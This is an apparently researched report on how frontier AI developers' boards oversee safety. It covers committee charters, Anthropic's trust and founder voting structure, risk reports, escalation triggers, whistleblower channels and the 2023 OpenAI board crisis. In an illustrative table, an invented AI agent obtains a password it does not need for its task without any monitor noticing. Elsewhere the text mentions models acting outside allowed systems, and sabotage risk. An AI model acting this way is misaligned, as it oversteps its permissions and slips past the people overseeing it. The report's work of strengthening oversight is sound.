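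The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to disclose whether each of the three committees has a charter. If one does, the company must either post the charter online or attach it at least once every three years to its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The company must also name each committee's members and report how often the committee met.

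Under the exchanges' rules, a company is "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee with a charter.

No exchange or SEC rule requires a company to have a safety committee, or to publish the committee's charter if it has one. But one SEC rule requires a listed company to describe its board's role in overseeing risk, and another requires its annual report to identify any committee that oversees cybersecurity and explain how that committee learns of threats. The cybersecurity disclosure is the first place to look to find out which directors deal with the theft of models.

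AI-specific rules give outsiders little more information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance practices, but they can describe those practices without releasing a charter. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send their framework to the European Commission's AI Office and have to publish a summary only if that would help reduce risk.

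A company can also replace a committee charter on its website without telling anyone, whereas it generally has to report an amendment to its certificate of incorporation within four business days.

### What the main developers publish

OpenAI is privately held, so the exchange and SEC rules on charters don't apply to it.

The older listed companies have assigned oversight of AI to committees that also have other duties. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the Audit and Compliance Committee oversees most major risks. Microsoft assigns "responsible AI", which includes fairness and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities, to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee and an independent privacy committee. The Federal Trade Commission required the privacy committee in a 2019 settlement, along with special protection against the removal of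 its members. Regulators can therefore impose a board committee and some of its terms, though in that case they acted after a violation.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares in 2026. SpaceX needs an audit committee charter, but xAI, as a subsidiary, has no separate duty to publish one.

| Developer and committee | Charter public? | AI safety named? | Power to halt? | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
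| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | No, though some of its terms are public | Yes | Yes, for releases | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano; Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as of 2024 |
| Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Not found | Yes, in the prospectus | Not found | Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell |
| Alphabet: Audit and Compliance Committee | Yes | Not in early 2024; current wording not confirmed | Not found | Listed in the proxy statement |
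| Microsoft: Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Yes | Microsoft assigns it responsible AI; charter wording not confirmed | Not found | Listed in the proxy statement |
| Meta: audit and risk oversight committee | Yes | Not confirmed | Not found | Listed in the proxy statement |
| xAI, under SpaceX | No safety committee found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The committee with the clearest power to stop a release has not made its governing resolution public. Companies that publish their committee charters do so largely because they are listed on a stock exchange. Whether a charter is public is therefore a poor guide to how strong the committee is.

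### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic does not appear to have published a charter for its safety and risk committee. Press reports often use "charter" to mean the company's proposed certificate of incorporation. Anthropic filed that certificate with its Form S-1, the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public, along with the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It made the S-1 public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

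The committee's two reported members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report on the filing carried by KSL. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, as Anthropic noted when he joined the board. Narasimhan has useful experience running a business that has to test its products before it sells them. But neither man built his career in machine learning, so unlike Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI, they probably need help to read a technical test report.

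A committee of two is also easily stalled. Under Delaware's default rules, both members have to attend and agree before it can act, so one member's illness, conflict of interest or disagreement is enough to stop it.

The committee's remit is known only in outline. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes it as a committee that helps oversee the safety and security of models. That wording gives it no power to make decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can proceed. The full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's risk report, but only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose much of the risk.

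Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer such decisions to the board. The committee could have stronger powers under an unpublished charter, but outsiders have no good reason to assume so until Anthropic publishes it.

### The trust and the founders

Anthropic's main structural check on its executives is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Class T is now a single share with no economic value, so the trustees neither gain nor lose money on it when the company does well.

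The trust has five seats. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists four trustees as of October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. His appointment filled one of two vacancies. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

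Anthropic describes the trustees' expertise as including AI safety, but none of these four is known mainly for work on it. Paul Christiano, who is known mainly for such work, was among the first trustees and left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. To choose directors well, trustees need to recognise who can understand safety test results, even if they don't understand every result themselves.

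The trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* explains that the trust can elect and remove directors, who can then dismiss him.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separate voting power through Founder LLC, a company they jointly own. It holds one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides. So while all seven remain, any four can outvote all public investors combined, and can decide the three board seats that the trust does not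 fill and shareholder proposals generally.

### The seventh seat

Press accounts differ on the other four seats. Stokel-Walker and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) assigns all four to the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* assigns it three, and describes a seventh director whom the trust nominates but can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee.

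The proposed certificate mostly reconciles the two versions. As Sharma reads it, the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, four of seven directors, but one of those four seats has additional approval requirements. The first accounts gave the right number but left out this condition. This report's source for the nominating committee giving the approval, and also having a say over removal, is HeadTopics, a news aggregator, so those details are worth checking in the certificate.

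If HeadTopics is right, the condition weakens the trust considerably, because the trust can freely fill only three seats, the same number as the founders. HeadTopics expects the founders to control the nominating committee. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it, so she would help decide who fills one of the trust's own seats. Nasdaq's rules would normally keep an executive off such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company, a status it has because the trust can elect most of the board.

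The condition also restrains the founders, who can fill the seat only with the trust's nominee. A director whom neither side can remove on its own may be freer than any other board member to vote on the merits.

An empty seat is a more immediate problem. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had still not replaced him as of 7 October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the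 deciding vote if the two groups split. If the certificate adopted for the listing keeps that rule, anyone able to delay the seventh appointment has something to gain by doing so.

### Who can overrule the trust

During the first three years of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, nobody outside the company could tell how secure the trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, a widely read 2024 criticism, raised the possibility that anyone who read the trust agreement would immediately see that the trust had no real power. The agreement was unpublished, so the author could not tell whether stockholders could easily override the trustees.

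The certificate of incorporation was available but confusing. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, from 2024, read it to mean that the trust's stock would exist in perpetuity unless the trust itself agreed to convert it, though the author thought this seemed crazy. By late 2025 stockholders could override the trust with 85 percent of the voting stock, or with 75 percent of the founders' shares plus set majorities of two groups of preferred stock. In October 2026 loops found no override in the latest certificate, inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, and asked Anthropic to publish it.

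Anthropic published the trust's terms less than three weeks later, as an exhibit to its S-1. This answers the basic complaint that the terms were secret, and it confirms part of the old suspicion. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a narrow set of matters. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very hard to change because several parties have to agree.

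These accounts are compatible. An override that needs the support of the founders and the staff is hard for outside investors to use, which protects the trust from the pressure its designers worried about most. It gives the trust less protection from the founders and employees, whom the trust is supposed to check. The founders run the company, and the employees work for them and own stock in it. Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote on an override. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023, but they and investors still got Altman's dismissal reversed.

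The founders' share can also expire. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, and the Class F and Class E shares disappear when it ends. The trust should then be much stronger, since both the founders and the employees would lose their special votes. KSL adds that directors would from then on serve staggered three-year terms, which would make replacing the board slower.

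Sharma found that outside shareholders, alone or as a group, can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined pool of voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, they would need around $100 billion in stock, while a suit over how directors balanced profit and public benefit would require at most $2 million. Anthropic, Founder LLC and the trustees can also enforce the agreement. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the trustees would therefore probably have to bring the case themselves.

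The older certificate referred to a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors. loops also asked for that agreement, and it is unclear whether it remained in force after the listing. Anthropic filed the trust agreement under an exhibit category for documents that SEC rules do not specifically require, so it may not have to file amendments to the agreement as promptly as amendments to the certificate.

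### Shareholders who asked for AI in a charter

Some investors have tried to get AI written into committee charters through shareholder votes. At Alphabet's 2024 annual meeting, the fund manager Trillium proposed amending the charter of the Audit and Compliance Committee to make it explicitly responsible for overseeing AI and checking that managers followed the company's AI principles. At Amazon the same year, a proposal called for a new board committee on AI risks. In 2025, Amazon's shareholders voted on a milder request, for an assessment of whether the board's structure was suited to overseeing AI.

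Both boards recommended voting against the 2024 proposals, arguing that existing committees oversaw these risks. Both proposals failed, and neither won more than about a tenth of the vote. The 2025 proposal at Amazon also failed.

Alphabet's result understates outside support. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes, so if they voted against the proposal, the share of other investors who backed it was roughly double the official figure, though still a small minority. At Anthropic, a similar proposal could not pass without the founders' support, because their 50.1 percent applies to shareholder proposals.

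The boards reasonably argued that a charter listing every current risk soon becomes dated, and that a new committee can duplicate work another one does well. But if a committee already oversees AI, saying so in its charter takes little effort and makes a particular group of directors answerable for the subject. Omitting it can also count against directors in court, as it did in the first Boeing case.

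### What publication achieves

The Boeing charters also show that outsiders can learn from what a public charter omits. The New York Stock Exchange required Boeing to post at least three of them. An investor who read those before the crashes could have seen that none covered aircraft safety, and could have asked the board who oversaw it.

Publication also lets outsiders notice changes. Anyone can buy a copy of a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation from the state, and people outside Anthropic have been comparing versions of its certificate for years. Through such a comparison, loops reported that the latest version had dropped a rule requiring certain decisions to be approved by 61 percent of the directors or by one director elected by investors. A secret agreement listed those decisions, so readers of the certificate never knew what the rule covered. Changes to OpenAI's safety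 committee are harder to follow, because OpenAI must report changes in the committee's authority to California's attorney general but not to the public.

A published charter can also hold directors to its terms. If the charter requires the committee to meet before each major release, a journalist, regulator or shareholder can ask whether the committee met. A director who wants to resist a chief executive can point to that requirement.

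A published charter doesn't prove that a committee does its work. It can require quarterly meetings that nobody holds, or grant a power to halt that the committee never uses. The SEC requires companies to report the number of meetings only for the audit, pay and nominating committees. Outsiders know about the OpenAI committee's two requests for delay only from Kolter's testimony. Ellen Aprill, the tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is really hard to know how well a company is governed, because companies have to disclose so little.

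Companies have a strong security argument for withholding test results, incident logs and minutes, which might show an attacker where a model or network is weak. The argument is much weaker for the charter itself, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many directors make a quorum, although a company might fairly withhold its emergency contact procedures.

Candour is a better reason to keep minutes private than charters, because minutes record what directors say, and directors who expect to read their own words in the press may stop voicing doubts. The more serious drawback of publishing charters is that it can make them vaguer. Because shareholders may later quote a specific promise in court, lawyers may advise the board to replace "must approve" with "reviews as appropriate". A vague public charter can be worse than a precise private one that directors follow, though outsiders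 can at least see that the public one is vague and press for better wording.

A company could publish more than the charter without exposing its secrets. For example, it could report how many times the committee met each year, who attended, how often the committee asked for a delay, and whether executives complied. Anthropic could include this information in its planned annual series of public benefit reports. The first, *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), contains the company's assessment of itself against its mission and closes with commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.

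### Questions for reading a charter

- Is this the charter itself, or a company's summary of it? What is its date, and how does it differ from the previous version?
- Can the committee approve, delay or stop something, or only review and recommend?
- Do its powers cover training and internal use, or only public release?
- If the committee does nothing, does the release go ahead?
- Who appoints and removes the members, and does any executive have a say?
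- Can the committee question staff and hire advisers without the executives' consent?
- Who can change the text, and whom must they tell?
- Who can enforce the charter if executives ignore it?
- What evidence outside the charter shows that the committee has met, asked for changes or refused something?

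## Getting safety information to the board

A charter can give a safety committee the right to see any document and question any employee, but directors still have to know what to ask for. They mostly learn about problems from people who choose to tell them. Safety information can reach them through scheduled reports from executives, urgent notices, private meetings with the heads of safety and security, internal audit, reports from employees, and outside evaluators. Each channel sometimes fails, so a board needs several that fail for different reasons.

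### Reports on a schedule

The papers that executives send the board before each meeting can cover the whole company, compare one quarter with the last, and put a named executive on record. But the people whose work the board is checking choose what goes in them. Even an honest manager who cuts forty pages of test results to two will tend to keep the conclusion and drop the doubts, and the next manager up may shorten the summary again.

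A frontier safety framework can set the minimum safety information that directors must receive. Anthropic seems to have the most detailed terms among the large developers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then "promptly" send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and staff comments on the report. The comments may be the most useful part, because Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence.

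However, the directors receive all this after the two executives have decided. Risk Reports also don't accompany every release, so customers could be using a model for months before a report covers it. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require anyone to send that analysis to directors. In April 2026, Anthropic added a requirement that the trust receive regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, but it didn't define "regular".

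The board and the trust vote on a Risk Report only if its case relies heavily on the risk from other developers, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. An executive therefore has a large say in whether their own decision goes to a vote. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote would have a reason to argue instead that the model's own risk is low. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, suggest that Anthropic could instead require board sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. Executives would find this requirement harder to avoid because it would depend on test scores.

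Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, executives have to send the Safety and Security Committee a report only if the committee asks for one. The framework does not provide for the regular technical reports that OpenAI promised the committee in 2024.

Under the February 2025 editions of their frameworks, Google DeepMind sent its plans for dangerous models to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, and Meta left release decisions to a leadership team. Neither edition required a report to the parent company's board. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, so the terms described here may no longer apply.

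California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A board could require executives to send it the full assessments before the summary goes to the state.

### What a useful report contains

A report is useful if it gives a director enough information to disagree with its conclusion. The table below compares two reports on the same invented model, and every sentence in the middle column could be true.

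| Subject | Reassuring report | Useful report |
|---|---|---|
| Margin to the threshold | "The model remains below the threshold for dangerous cyber capability." | "The model solved 52 percent of the test tasks, and the threshold is 60. The previous model solved 38 percent. Another gain of that size would take the next model past the threshold." |
| Disagreement among staff | "Internal reviewers supported the release." | "Nine of eleven reviewers supported the release. Two objected that testers had used an earlier version of the model. Their memo follows in full." |
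| Exceptions | "The company complied with its framework in all material respects." | "The head of research let 40 staff use the model for nine days before security testing ended." |
| Near misses | "No safety incidents occurred." | "An agent obtained a password that it did not need for its task. An engineer noticed by chance. The monitoring system raised no alert." |
| Gaps in testing | "Extensive testing found no serious concerns." | "Testers ran out of time before they could test the model with internet access, which customers will have." |

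The margin matters most for a board that meets only a few times a year, because a model described as "below the threshold" could be far from it or could cross it next month. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure the margin. A company first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then pairs a risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tasks, with a control indicator, such as the share of attacks that its safeguards block. The company's tolerance and the risk score it counts as dangerous together determine the minimum strength of the safeguards. If the company can't reach that minimum, it pauses development until it can.

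A board report on this model would show how close the model is to the dangerous score and how far the safeguards exceed the required level. Someone has to estimate how a test score translates into real harm, which is difficult. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, for instance on which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Experts can be wrong, so directors should ask how far apart their estimates were.

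A margin is also only as reliable as the test used to measure it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed several lapses, which it still lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can look less capable, and so further from a threshold, than it is. Tests in one field were not designed to show the margin the policy required, and one round of testing finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

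That may well be right, and the disclosure is a reasonable template for the "exceptions" and "gaps in testing" rows of the table. Anthropic's current policy requires Risk Reports to cover changes in safeguards, decisions to use certain models internally between reports, and missed safety goals. Its list doesn't mention near misses or gaps in testing, so the company's directors would have to ask for those separately.

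A board can make omissions easier to spot by requiring the same headings in every safety report, so that an executive with nothing to report under "near misses" has to write "none" and sign it. Long reports can mislead too, because a director with 200 pages to read in a few days will probably read only the executive summary. The board can ask the people who ran the tests to write that summary.

### When a strict rule discourages a frank answer

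Staff, like executives, can have a reason to soften a report. If the company must stop work when a model crosses a threshold, the staff who decide whether it has done so know that a yes will stop the work.

Under Anthropic's old policy, the next thresholds would have required the company to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause in development, perhaps for years, or something close to one. The company's leaders thought that models might well reach those thresholds within two years. In this situation, he wrote, it "felt like our risk assessment was subject to distortive pressure". Williams and Freund said more bluntly that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

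Pressure of this kind does the most damage when the evidence is unclear, as it was by then. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic). To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

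No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic changed a result, and one episode suggests otherwise. In May 2025 the company adopted burdensome protections against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky was also defending a change he had pushed for, so he had some reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. His account is still useful because staff rarely admit in public that a safety rule put pressure on their assessments.

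Anthropic responded by removing much of the consequence. Its new policy no longer implies that the company will pause whenever it can't keep risks low. Several commenters on Karnofsky's post on the online forum LessWrong thought this gave up the main point of the policy, and one thought the new version was less safe. A board could instead keep the consequence but separate it from the measurement. Before anyone discusses what the company would have to do, the testers would give directors their scores and their estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The directors could also ask someone with no stake in the launch to write the strongest case that the model has crossed it.

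### Thirteen weeks between meetings

Even a frank report can arrive too late. The following arithmetic is invented, but the meeting schedule is a common one.

If a board meets every 13 weeks and a safety problem is equally likely to arise at any time, the next meeting will be 6.5 weeks away on average and 13 weeks away at most. If some measured capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in the three months between meetings. When directors meet in March to discuss a test run just after their December meeting, the company's models may therefore be about 1.7 times as capable on that measure as the ones tested.

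The actual delay is likely to be longer. If executives finish the papers two weeks before each meeting, a problem waits for the next set of papers and then another two weeks, for an average of 8.5 weeks. Uneven gaps between meetings also lengthen the wait. A board that alternates between gaps of 20 weeks and 6 weeks holds as many meetings, but the average wait rises from 6.5 weeks to about 8.4 because more problems arise during the long gaps.

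Problems cluster around training runs and launches, so a board meeting just before each launch would catch more of them than we would expect if problems arose at random times. A 1.7-fold increase in a capability might add no danger, or it might let a novice use the model to do serious harm, so danger doesn't grow in proportion to capability.

### Notices that can't wait

An escalation trigger shortens the delay by requiring staff or executives to inform the board within a fixed time after a specified event. Boeing's board adopted one after the 737 MAX crashes, with a 24-hour limit for serious incidents. At an AI developer, the events might include a test score within ten points of a threshold, a model acting outside the systems it is allowed to use, a suspected theft of a model, or an executive overruling the safety team.

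A trigger usually fails because someone has to decide that the event has occurred. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must "promptly" notify the board of a breach once it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. "Promptly" sets no specific number of days, and both conditions depend on an investigation that the company runs. A serious allegation can therefore wait for the next quarterly update if investigators have not finished checking it.

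Counting the deadline from the first suspicion would avoid much of this. The first notice can be two sentences long and turn out to be wrong. Giving two people the duty to send it, such as the head of safety and the head of security, also keeps one person's doubt from delaying it. Directors have to accept false alarms without blaming the sender, or the next notice will come later.

SB 53's deadlines for reporting to the government are a useful outer limit for informing the board. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute sets no deadline for telling the board, so a company without its own rule for doing so could inform the state before it informs its directors.

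A list of triggers for notifying the board will miss events that nobody at the company has noticed and events that nobody thought to list. A catch-all trigger, such as "anything a reasonable director would want to know today", covers some of the unlisted events.

### Private meetings, auditors and outside evaluators

Some information never gets into a written report because the person who has it doesn't want to contradict the chief executive in writing or in front of colleagues. In a private session, without other executives in the room, the heads of safety and security can tell directors that a launch date left too little time for testing, or that the team asked for computing power and didn't get it.

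The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet separately with internal and outside auditors, so directors of listed companies are familiar with private sessions. These sessions work best as a fixed item at every meeting. If the committee asks for one only when it suspects something, the request amounts to an accusation, and people will avoid making it. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its committee would engage regularly with the safety and security teams, but did not specify whether executives would be in the room.

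A safety head whose pay and job depend on the chief executive may be guarded with the board even in private. The board can reduce that dependence by requiring its approval before anyone dismisses the safety head or cuts their pay. It can also ask the same few questions each time they meet, such as "What did you recommend that the company didn't do?", so that a candid answer seems routine rather than disloyal.

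Internal auditors can test the other reports, for instance by checking ten statements from last quarter's safety report against the original logs. But audits are slow, and an auditor who checks only procedures can approve a process that produces bad judgments. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which is designed to cover procedure, not outcomes. Anthropic's policy does not specify that the findings go to the board.

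Outside evaluators can challenge the judgments themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors who report to a board committee. Anthropic has part of this arrangement. Its trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, while the board is only consulted. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information.

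Directors could wait about five weeks for a second opinion, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report. Unless the trust requests a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only when a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Williams and Freund, who wrote before the trust could request reviews, thought that outside such narrow conditions Anthropic would in effect be reviewing its own work.

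Outside evaluators can agree with a company's conclusion and still find fault with its methods. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, questioned the methodology of an Anthropic Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. A director who asked only whether METR agreed with the company would miss the criticism, which is more useful than the agreement. Evaluators also see only what the company lets them test, and those who hope for more work have a reason to be polite. Reporting directly to the committee and being paid from its budget would help more with the pressure to be polite than with the limited access.

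### Lines that bypass the chief executive

SB 53 requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the statute's rules on frontier AI. The employee needs only to believe in good faith that the information points to one of these. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken.

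The company must also share the disclosures, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. This guarantees directors some information that the chief executive might prefer to keep from them, but the executives normally see it at the same time. Details in a technical complaint can easily identify its author, so a careful company would remove them from the executives' copy.

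The statute's main limit is that its anonymous process covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer or contractor who notices something alarming may not qualify. The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

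Anthropic's own policy covers more people and includes less serious problems. Its 2025 Transparency Hub, which summarizes the company's voluntary commitments, listed three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy specifies a route to the board only for reports of possible breaches.

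Under version 3.4, staff can choose who receives such a report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, "whether substantiated or not". That last phrase is the best part of the policy because, without it, investigators could keep a complaint from the directors by finding that it had no merit.

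If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The main text has no similar rule for a report about the chief executive. A board member may also not be independent, since Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and executives, so it would be safer to name an independent director. Anthropic keeps more detailed rules in a separate policy on noncompliance reporting and retaliation. In February 2026 it added reporting channels to that policy and a way for staff to ask informally whether something is a breach (Anthropic).

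The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) is a good source of questions for a board that wants to test its own arrangements. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers whether the people who handle complaints can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. The strictest timetables in the survey allow seven days for an acknowledgement, 30 for an update and 90 for an outcome. They also let the employee go to the board or to regulators if the company misses a deadline. That right matters more than the exact deadlines, because a slow investigation can keep a complaint from being addressed, just as a dismissive one can.

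### Four layers and a direct line

A direct line to the board adds more when the normal route is less reliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher's concern has to pass through a team leader, a department head, the head of safety and the chief executive. If each of them passes it on with probability 0.8, which seems generous, the chance that the board hears of it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent.

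Suppose there is also a direct line to the board that works half the time, independently of the managers. The board misses the concern only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30, so the concern reaches the board about 70 percent of the time. Without a direct line, two difficult reforms would each do slightly less. Removing two of the four layers would get the concern to the board 64 percent of the time, and persuading every manager to pass on nine concerns in ten would get it there about 66 percent of the time.

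The calculation assumes that each manager decides independently, that all are equally likely to pass the concern on, and that it arrives intact. In practice a concern often arrives weakened, which may be worse than not arriving, because directors then believe they have dealt with it. Managers also influence each other. All four may be reluctant to pass the concern on in the week before a big launch but willing to on a quiet day.

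The most doubtful assumption is that the two routes are independent. If employees who fear their manager also distrust the anonymous direct line, both routes tend to fail together. The share of concerns reaching the board is just 50 percent in the worst case, where managers pass on only concerns that the direct line would have delivered anyway, and 91 percent if the two routes never carry the same concern. A board can raise that share by separating the direct line from the management chain, with an outside company running it, an independent director reading the reports, and no way for anyone in the chain to find out who used it.

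### Do direct lines undermine executives?

Chief executives have sensible reasons to dislike letting staff report directly to the board. A manager can't run a team whose members go to the board whenever they lose an argument. Part-time directors may also hear one side of a technical dispute, believe it, and interfere. If many staff use the reporting line, directors will spend their time on complaints about office politics and miss serious reports, such as one about a stolen model. Writing, sorting and answering reports also takes safety staff away from making the models safer. Karnofsky similarly worried that strict safety policies in general could divert these staff from their priorities and encourage people to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

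Directors interfere with management by giving employees orders, not by listening to them. A committee can therefore adopt a rule that its members may listen to any employee but instruct none. Members who hear a concern take it to the chief executive and ask for an answer, unless it is about the chief executive. Asking for an answer also protects executives from being judged on a one-sided account. An executive who handles complaints well loses little under this rule, and may prefer it to learning of a problem from the press.

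Sorting complaints can mostly keep directors from being flooded with them. Directors need a quarterly list of all complaints, with a line on each, and immediate notice of the few that suggest serious danger. Anthropic's policy works roughly this way. But if the person sorting the complaints works for the chief executive, the reporting line no longer bypasses management. An unusually honest company might not need an independent sorter, but directors can't know in advance whether theirs is one. For most companies, an employee of the committee or an outside law firm that it hires could do the job.

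The two Boeing cases suggest that sending a board more warnings does not give shareholders more to sue over, contrary to what lawyers sometimes say. The court dismissed the claim against the well-informed board, while the claim against the poorly informed board ended in a large settlement.

The objection that reporting to the board takes up staff time is harder to answer. A board can limit that time by asking for existing documents, such as test logs, reviewers' comments and the summaries sent to California, before it commissions new ones. It can also drop any regular report that has not led a director to ask a question in a year. Even so, the people who know most about a model's dangers will spend some hours explaining them to directors instead of working to reduce them, which will be a noticeable loss for a company short of safety staff.

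## How communication broke down at OpenAI in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because, in its view, he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Directors say that Altman had kept important facts from them. The board also gave staff, investors and the public very little reason to accept his dismissal.

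OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and the nonprofit's board oversaw both. Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independent directors held shares in OpenAI, and the board had no duty to increase investors' profits.

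### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 over a different question. Musk, who co-founded the company and left in 2018, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Former directors and executives testified about the board at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, several of them through recorded depositions, which are sworn interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial.

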